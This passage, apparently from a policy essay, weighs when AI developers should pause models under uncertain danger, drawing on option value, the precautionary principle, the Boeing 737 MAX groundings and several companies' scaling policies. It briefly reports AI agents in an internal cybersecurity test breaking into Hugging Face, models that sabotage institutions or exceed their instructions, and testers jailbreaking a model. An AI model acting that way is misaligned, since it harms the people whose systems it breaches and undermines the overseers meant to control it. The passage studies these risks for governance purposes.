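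Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value" or, in this setting, "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and some prospect of learning more. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from work Claude Henry published the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knew how much later generations would value it. Because a government can build on the land later but cannot restore the wilderness once it has built, preserving it for now has extra value, even to someone who is not especially risk-averse.

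People calling for a pause most often neglect the condition that the developer must have a prospect of learning something from it. If the month of tests in the example could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, the developer would spend $50 million and face the same decision, with the same 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A test that catches four dangerous models in five, with no false alarms, would still make waiting worth $1.55 billion. An option value argument for delay therefore needs a named test and some estimate of its accuracy.

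Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result is limited by their assumption that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts about a model, such as what thousands of strangers will try to do with it, come only from use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes a small pilot, which teaches the company something while leaving the larger decision open, from waiting, which keeps the decision open but builds no experience. A developer that is unsure about publishing a model's weights can similarly run the model as a monitored service first.

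According to the same study, a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the downside is limited and there is a real choice at the end. A developer that has promised investors a release date, and would publish whatever the tests found, gets no option value from a delay. A developer gets very little if a competitor is about to publish equally capable weights, because attackers will then have the capability anyway.

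*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pauses in AI development. In its model, a month's pause adds some danger because existing systems keep running, but that month's research makes all later development safer. With the paper's starting numbers, a month adds 0.00235 to the cumulative hazard and the research removes about 0.119. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of the harm from 75% to 40%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a month of research initially removes more than 8% of the remaining danger. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would only add danger. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory then resumes exactly the path it would have followed without the pause, which a company trying to recover a year of lost revenue might not do.

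### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a danger before anyone has proved it. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, calls such weak versions sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). The threshold formula is consistent with them, since it can support a pause even when the suspicion has only a 4% chance of being true.

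The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sunstein (2003) sums it up as "better safe than sorry", meaning that caution is required until somebody has established safety. For AI this would be close to a permanent ban, because tests can seldom show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Sunstein's main objection is that precautions carry risks of their own. A regulator who forbids a new drug leaves patients with the disease, and one who closes nuclear plants may get more coal smoke. Applied consistently, the strong principle forbids both acting and not acting, so he calls it paralysing. People who find the principle helpful have usually looked at only one of the two dangers. The objection seems right, and it is why the formula includes *c*.

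*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower versions of the precautionary principle. The first is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This turns Arrow and Fisher's argument into a rule. The second is that when a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case.

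*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives Sunstein's reasons for the second rule. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The paper also distinguishes risk, where someone can put a probability on the outcome, from uncertainty, where nobody can. A casino faces risk, but a developer asking whether a criminal group will use its three-day-old model to attack the power grid is much nearer to uncertainty. In practice, the 0.1% in the worked example would be somebody's opinion.

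The catastrophic principle does not specify how much extra precaution to take. The formula is neutral about risk, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Someone who thinks the small chance of the larger loss is worse can multiply the expected harm by a factor, and a factor of two lowers the threshold from 4% to 2%. Using an explicit factor is better than exaggerating the probability to get the desired answer.

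The meaning of "irreversible" is also somewhat unclear. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein observes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses are unique and therefore irreplaceable. The *r* in the formula concerns whether people can undo the damage. A bank can restore a stolen balance almost completely, but nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, and paying the patients compensates them without undoing the leak. Counting compensation as reversal would make nearly every harm look reversible.

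### Vast losses, guessed numbers and harm to defenders

The formula appears to let anyone justify a pause by assuming a large enough loss. If someone values human extinction at $10 quadrillion and keeps the other assumptions, the threshold falls to 1 in 250,000. No test could bring the estimated probability that low for any capable model, so the rule would seem to require pausing all of them on a rumour alone.

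Part of the answer is that the other assumptions should change too. A 0.1% daily chance that criminals cause $50 billion of damage is already a bold guess, and using the same 0.1% for extinction is much bolder. If a suspicion of 1 in 250,000 is enough to pause this model, it is also enough to pause every model like it, which would mean losing the whole technology rather than $20 million a day. A needless pause also carries a tiny probability of disaster, since it might remove the tool that would have stopped a different catastrophe.

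These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A practical fix is to require some evidence specific to the model, traceable to the person who produced it, before doing the calculation. This minimum does not follow from the mathematics, and it may delay the response to a real danger. It still seems worth having, because without it whoever tells the most frightening story decides whether to pause. The minimum should be low, though, because a 4% suspicion backed by a replicated test is not far-fetched, and Sunstein's point about people who underestimate catastrophic losses applies to it.

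Another fair objection is that all the inputs are guesses. Suppose experts agree only that a pause would cost between $10 million and $40 million a day and prevent between 30% and 70% of the harm, and that the possible loss is between $50 billion and $1 trillion, with a daily chance of between 0.01% and 1%. The threshold could then be as low as 0.14% or far above 100%, so they couldn't use the formula to decide what to do.

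It is more useful to work backwards and calculate how likely the harm must be to justify a pause. If the suspicion stands at 9% and the other figures are those in the table, a pause is worth its cost when the expected daily harm is above about $444 million. For a $50 billion loss, this requires a daily chance of about 0.9%, or roughly 12% within two weeks. An expert who could not estimate the daily chance from scratch may still be quite confident that 12% is too high. For a $1 trillion loss, the required chance within two weeks is about 0.6%, which is harder to dismiss. This narrows the disagreement to whether the chance of such a loss is above the threshold, which people who know about attackers can discuss. It also helps if someone other than the developer supplies some of the inputs, since the developer has sales at stake.

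The most serious objection is that a pause can do irreversible harm, even though the developer can end it at any time. If criminals get into a hospital's network through a hole that its security staff would have found with the model that week, lifting the pause later will not undo the harm to patients.

Harm of this kind belongs in *c*, and adding it there is easy if it is the same whether or not the suspicion is true. Often it won't be. A model that really can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems is also the one that defenders most need, so withdrawing it does more damage if the suspicion is right. If *d* is this additional daily harm to defenders, the threshold becomes

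p* = c / (a × h × (1 − r) − d)

With the $1 trillion loss and *d* at $100 million, the threshold rises only from 4% to 5%. With the $50 billion loss, a pause prevents $25 million a day, and a *d* of $10 million raises the threshold above 100%. If *d* is as large as the harm prevented, no evidence justifies the pause. The defenders' case is therefore strong against pausing over moderate harms and much weaker against pausing over vast ones, unless the harm to defenders is also vast. A developer that can keep serving trusted defenders while shutting out everyone else avoids much of the problem.

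### The Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash

Aviation regulators faced a similar, unusually well-documented decision in 2018 and 2019. The danger was less hypothetical than the danger from a suspected AI capability, because an aircraft had already crashed. But the US regulator still had to decide, based on a risk estimate, whether to ground that type of aircraft while the manufacturer worked on a fix.

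On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive to airlines on how crews should recover. The directive did not mention MCAS, which pilots had not known about.

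On 3 December the FAA estimated that if Boeing left the software as it was, a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes in 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly until then.

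The estimate of one crash every two years is an average over decades and mostly describes a fleet that did not yet exist. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate amounts to one crash in about 9,400 aircraft-years. Perhaps 400 aircraft would be flying, on average, in the seven months before the fix, which makes about 230 aircraft-years and a 2.5% chance of a crash. The FAA's figures imply about 190 deaths per crash, so the expected number of deaths was about five. This calculation is rough and not the FAA's own, but it shows how officials could see a forecast of 15 crashes and still think there was time to fix the aircraft without grounding it.

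The problem was the analysis's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. At a hearing in December 2019, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, compared this with what had happened. MCAS had misfired on a Lion Air flight whose crew recovered, and then on the flight that crashed, a success rate of 50%.

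If half of all crews fail instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of crashes before July 2019 rises fiftyfold, from 0.025 to more than one. The 50% rate was probably too pessimistic, since it came from only two flights, whose crews had not seen the directive. But even if only one crew in ten failed, the expected number would be 0.25. The decision to keep flying therefore depended on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which the FAA had little reason to trust.

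Boeing had better evidence. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfire, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. The House investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

The repair date was also a guess. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take "six weeks-ish". American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports a deadline of 12 April 2019, and the FAA had allowed until July. In September 2020 the aircraft was still out of service. A risk that is tolerable for six weeks may not be tolerable for two years, so an official who accepts a danger "until the fix" should also decide what happens if the fix is late. Exposure to the risk also grew, because Boeing delivered nearly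 150 more of the aircraft between the first and second crashes.

The FAA and Boeing defended the decision. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, said the analysis was meant to determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that an FAA review board had found the directive sufficient in the meantime. At the hearing, Dickson also said the agency had not really known the root cause. He later undercut this in written answers, saying that the FAA knew about the faulty sensor and MCAS after the accident and had decided when it issued the directive that Boeing would have to change the design.

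On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The December decision can be faulted because its key assumption was doubtful at the time. The second crash does not by itself prove the decision wrong, since events with a 2.5% probability do happen. In the formula, *a* was close to 1, because passengers could take other aircraft and grounding would have prevented nearly all of the harm, and *r* was 0, because nobody can undo a death. The choice therefore depended on the cost of grounding and on *h*, which the FAA had calculated with an optimistic guess.

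### Three days in March

After the second crash, regulators reached opposite decisions from much the same public information. By 12 March, those in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. They considered the resemblance between two crashes of a new model within five months sufficient reason to do so.

The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had a common cause. On 11 March it told other countries that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. The next evening its acting head, Dan Elwell, said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the agency's testimony to Congress two months later, described "data-driven decision making" as the FAA's guiding principle throughout.

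Some of the FAA's own engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the Boeing 737 MAX during the investigation because the accidents looked alike, The Independent reports. On 12 March one of them drafted an analysis that put the danger at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official took this to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, an account of the inspector general's later investigation. Nobody finished the draft or sent it through management review, because detailed flight data were missing.

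However, AVweb quotes the inspector general's finding that early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. MCAS works only when the wing flaps are up, and on the morning of 13 March Boeing told the FAA that investigators had found a part at the crash site showing that they were. Refined satellite data also showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded the fleet at three o'clock that afternoon.

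The engineer's estimate of a 25% chance of another crash in 60 days implies a risk of about 1.4% over the three-day wait for the whole fleet, and less for the 74 aircraft that US airlines operated. If the FAA had known that decisive evidence would arrive by Wednesday, waiting for it would have been defensible. But the FAA did not know that, and Elwell's statement set no date by which the agency would act without the data. The final report on the cause of the first crash took a year. If the FAA had waited even two months, the risk by the engineer's estimate would have been 25%.

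The foreign regulators were right to act sooner. They also had less to lose, since the manufacturer was American and a mistaken grounding would have meant some cancelled flights for their airlines. The FAA treated missing data as a reason to keep flying, which is contrary to even the mild Rio version of the precautionary principle. Its December decision was much worse than its March one, because it accepted seven months of exposure on an assumption it could have tested in a simulator within weeks, whereas in March it waited three days for evidence that investigators were already collecting.

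None of the regulators had published a probability at which it would ground an aircraft, so outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept. HSToday reports that the inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, and that the agency agreed.

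## The triggers that AI companies have written down

Several AI companies have published rules on when they will hold a model back. In these if-then commitments, a company promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023.

Tests seldom settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, so the decision to pause depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A company that must show its model is safe has to hold it back while a suspicion is unresolved, but a company that only has to stop once someone shows the model is dangerous can go ahead.

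### The early promises

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not yet meet the safety requirements for a model's level. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

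In October 2024 Anthropic took on more of the burden of proof. Under the second version of its policy, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than rely on preset tests, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The second version kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

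These promises allowed exceptions from the start. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version added a more ordinary exception. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided that it added little to the total risk and said so publicly. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

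Anthropic also checked its own compliance after the first year of its policy. It found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which is the most serious kind of error for a policy meant to catch dangerous capabilities.

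### The current rules side by side

| Company and version | Example of a threshold | What the company has to show | What happens otherwise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | A "strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely, but this binds Anthropic only in some competitive situations | ASL-3 safeguards in every case, delay in a few | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
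| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | High: no release. Critical: no further development | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps people with modest resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | No general release | Internal governance councils |
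| DeepSeek (December 2026) | The model matches or beats the world's best in a risk area | A documented margin of safety | Weights stay private | Internal ethics committee |

None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company a veto. Whatever power governments have to stop a release comes from elsewhere.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's table of thresholds separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The demand for a strong argument is one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these unilaterally. For weapons that already exist, it commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects to meet the industry standard for these weapons too, but does not guarantee it.

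Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns automated research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks, although they were the danger that alarmed OpenAI about Astra.

The threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon is unusually precise. A model crosses it if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's biological threshold similarly uses the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline prevents a model from dropping below the threshold merely because competitors' models have become equally dangerous. But it does not show whether withholding the model today would leave an attacker less capable, which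 is what matters for a pause.

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will hold a model back because of what its competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will demand a strong argument from itself and delay development and deployment until it has one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
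- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but could not automate Anthropic's research would trigger neither promise.

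That threshold is also hard to pin down, as Anthropic admits. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

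The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. This safeguard is sensible because any company in a race can make that claim. Outside experts, who can criticise a decision but not block it, must review the assessment if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review.

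Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A company has this freedom even without a policy, and outsiders cannot use the statement to predict what Anthropic would do.

The policy is poorly suited to warnings that arrive after release. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, but it sets no deadline for responding when an outsider reports a dangerous ability in a deployed model. Its plans for ASL-3, published in 2024, described a rapid response to jailbreaks in which Anthropic would patch the safeguards and could adjust the model's instructions if a patch was not ready. The plans did not mention withdrawing the model.

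### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can attack many hardened systems without human help.

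A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or if stolen. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Of the rules compared here, this comes closest to a mandatory pause, and it applies before anyone has misused the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first applied the Critical level to Astra.

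OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the decision, which a board committee can overrule. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently minimize," so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the company had met its standard.

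Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI said on 18 November that it was also introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These will require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

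The new requirement moves more of the burden of proof onto the company and covers a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. It would be a clear improvement if the company also kept the rule about halting development. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold just as its models reach it, but outsiders should then put less trust in the thresholds its models have not reached yet.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

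Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before general release. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary, lists some of the factors in that decision: how often the model refuses, how easily users could get around the safeguards, how widely the company will deploy the model, and what misuse has already occurred. For models that could speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

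The burden of proof is therefore on Google DeepMind, much as it was on Anthropic under the 2024 policy. Google DeepMind also considers the safeguards on other companies' models when it makes this judgement. If those are weak, a risk can look acceptable by comparison, so the company could comply with its framework while protection fell across the industry.

### DeepSeek's rule on weights

DeepSeek ranks its models against other companies' models separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest downloadable model in that area. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest downloadable model but falls short of the best closed models, and an L3 model matches or beats the best closed models as well (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

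DeepSeek can publish the weights of an L1 model once the model passes the applicable safety tests. For L2 and L3 models, it must also analyse how close the remaining risk comes to its "red lines", and its ethics committee must approve publication. At L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default unless the analysis finds a margin of safety, which it must record internally. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

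These levels are much easier to apply than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because ranking two models on the same tests doesn't require anyone to estimate what a novice could do with either. They also roughly track marginal capability. But a ranking does not measure danger. If another company publishes stronger weights, a model that was L2 becomes L1 without becoming any safer. And if the best closed models are dangerous in some area, a model just behind them may be dangerous too, yet it faces only the L2 rules.

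The strictest rule may rarely apply in the near future, because DeepSeek would reach L3 only by matching the best closed models in a risk area, and downloadable models still trail them. The margin of safety is also hard for outsiders to check. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that DeepSeek admits its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it thinks that necessary.

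Even so, this is a large change in a year. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025. Actualno cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of the models. DeepSeek's commercial identity depends on publishing its best weights, but it has now accepted in writing that it may have to keep them private.

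### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

When developers bear the burden of proof, inconclusive tests lead them to classify a model as if it had the dangerous capability, as a precaution. Companies did this several times in 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic was the first company to act on a suspected but unproven capability, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial tested only planning, which is still a long way from producing a weapon. Anthropic released the model with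 ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that target weapons-related requests and tighter protection against theft of the weights.

Anthropic's change log shows that on 14 May it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who knows how to steal the model's weights. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which a jailbreak makes more likely than a theft does. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can easily change what a trigger requires shortly before it has to comply.

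In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it classified the model as High. A month earlier it had warned that it expected upcoming models to reach that level, so the safeguards were largely ready: training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, and action against accounts that misused the system.

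OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had tested it on hacking contests, known software flaws and simulated networks. The results did not prove that the model had reached the High capability level, but OpenAI could not rule it out. The company added monitoring and gave vetted security professionals wider access than ordinary users had.

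In all three cases the evidence was strong performance on tests that stop short of the real task, and the company responded by strengthening safeguards and releasing the model. The decision formula helps show why this was attractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the possible loss is $50 billion, with the same 0.1% daily chance as before, and that new safeguards cost $0.5 million a day and prevent 40% of the harm. If the suspicion is true, the safeguards save $20 million a day, so they pay for themselves if there is at least a 2.5% chance that it is true. A pause that prevented 50% of the harm at a cost of $20 million a day needed a probability of 80%.

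Safeguards also weaken the case for a pause, because the pause then prevents only the remaining 10 percentage points of harm. With a possible loss of $1 trillion, the probability that justifies a pause rises from 4% to almost 20%. If the safeguards prevent only 10% of the harm, however, it rises only to about 5%. The case for releasing a suspect model with extra safeguards therefore depends on how well they work, and UK testers jailbroke GPT-5.5 quickly enough to give some reason for doubt. If a company cannot measure how dangerous a model is, it should at least test how long the safeguards resist jailbreaking.

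Precautionary classification has a political weakness too. Anthropic (2026) found that uncertain evidence was enough to justify its own new safeguards, but not to persuade other companies or governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

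The same problem was appearing with automated research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if the question were still open. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

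### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company gave three reasons: ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the highest safety levels that one company might be unable to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it argued that changing the policy openly was more honest, which seems right.

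The central argument, which the current policy repeats, is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Critics regard the rewrite as a broken commitment. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it binds a company when pausing would hurt it. By its own account, Anthropic gave up the promise before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful competitors carried on.

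Other people had also relied on the commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic, where he is chief executive, because of some responsible practice. He tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". But if companies copy one another's commitments to attract staff, they can also follow when one company drops a commitment.

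Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic pushes other companies to race by racing to lead the field so that they will follow its example. He considers the standard it wants them to follow still "woefully inadequate". In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) describes growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally.

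How strong Anthropic's argument is depends on what a pause is supposed to prevent. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's model, withdrawing one model prevents very little, and the argument is nearly decisive. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Had OpenAI paused its internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, those agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever other companies were doing. (Another company's agents might cause a similar incident, but that would be an additional harm.)

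The length of the pause also matters. A developer that stops training until it can resist attacks by the most capable states might wait for years and fall far behind. Restricting a deployed model for two weeks while testers check a report would lose it some revenue and customers, but would not let its least careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic's reasons are mostly about the first kind of pause, yet the appendix on competitors treats development and deployment together. Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to short deployment pauses without accepting the danger it describes.

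Anthropic has since shown that it can delay some work on its own. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January, to improve safeguards and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

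Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence that investors do not punish a careful company, because the encryption rumours were also moving the shares at about that time. The case shows that a company can withstand a six-week delay, but it provides little evidence about a six-month one.

Both companies now want rules that would make others slow down too. Amodei proposes legislation that would let regulators block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially (РБК-Україна, *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*). Developers would first have to prove that they can monitor what their models do.

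Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes an earlier trigger proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on a common ceiling and not exceed it until they could monitor their models better. One proposed measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, its logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones.

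A single perplexity limit would be far easier to enforce than a "strong argument", but companies use different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Better training after the initial stage can also make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. A company that had to meet only this limit could comply while its model became steadily better at breaking into computers. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

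## Choosing how much to pause, for how long, and when to resume

A developer that decides to act on a suspicion still has to choose how much to stop. It can leave the model running and watch users more closely, withdraw it from everyone, or take one of several measures in between. Broader measures usually prevent more harm but have greater downsides.

The threshold formula can compare two measures with each other as well as a pause with doing nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspected capability would cause an expected $50 million of harm a day if it exists. Limiting the model to vetted users prevents 45% of that harm and costs $4 million a day. Withdrawing the model altogether prevents 50% and costs $20 million a day. The limit is worthwhile if the capability is at least about 18% likely to exist. Full withdrawal costs another $16 million a day and prevents only another $2.5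 million of harm, so it isn't worth the extra cost even if the capability is certain to exist. If the expected harm is $1 billion a day, the extra 5% is worth $50 million, and full withdrawal is the better choice above a probability of 32%.

### Six measures, from narrow to broad

| Measure | Danger it suits | Evidence that can justify it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Harm that takes many steps, so staff can interrupt it | A credible report that nobody has reproduced yet | One answer is enough to do the damage |
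| Blocking one kind of request | Misuse of one ability that testers can describe | A reproduced jailbreak that exposes something dangerous | Users can split the task into harmless-looking pieces |
| Vetted users only | A broad ability that attackers and defenders both want | Strong test results that leave the capability possible | Stolen accounts, or a model that breaks rules unprompted |
| Restricting internal use | A model that exceeds its instructions, or theft of its weights | Misbehaviour in tests, or a suspected capability at the highest level | Misuse of a version already on sale |
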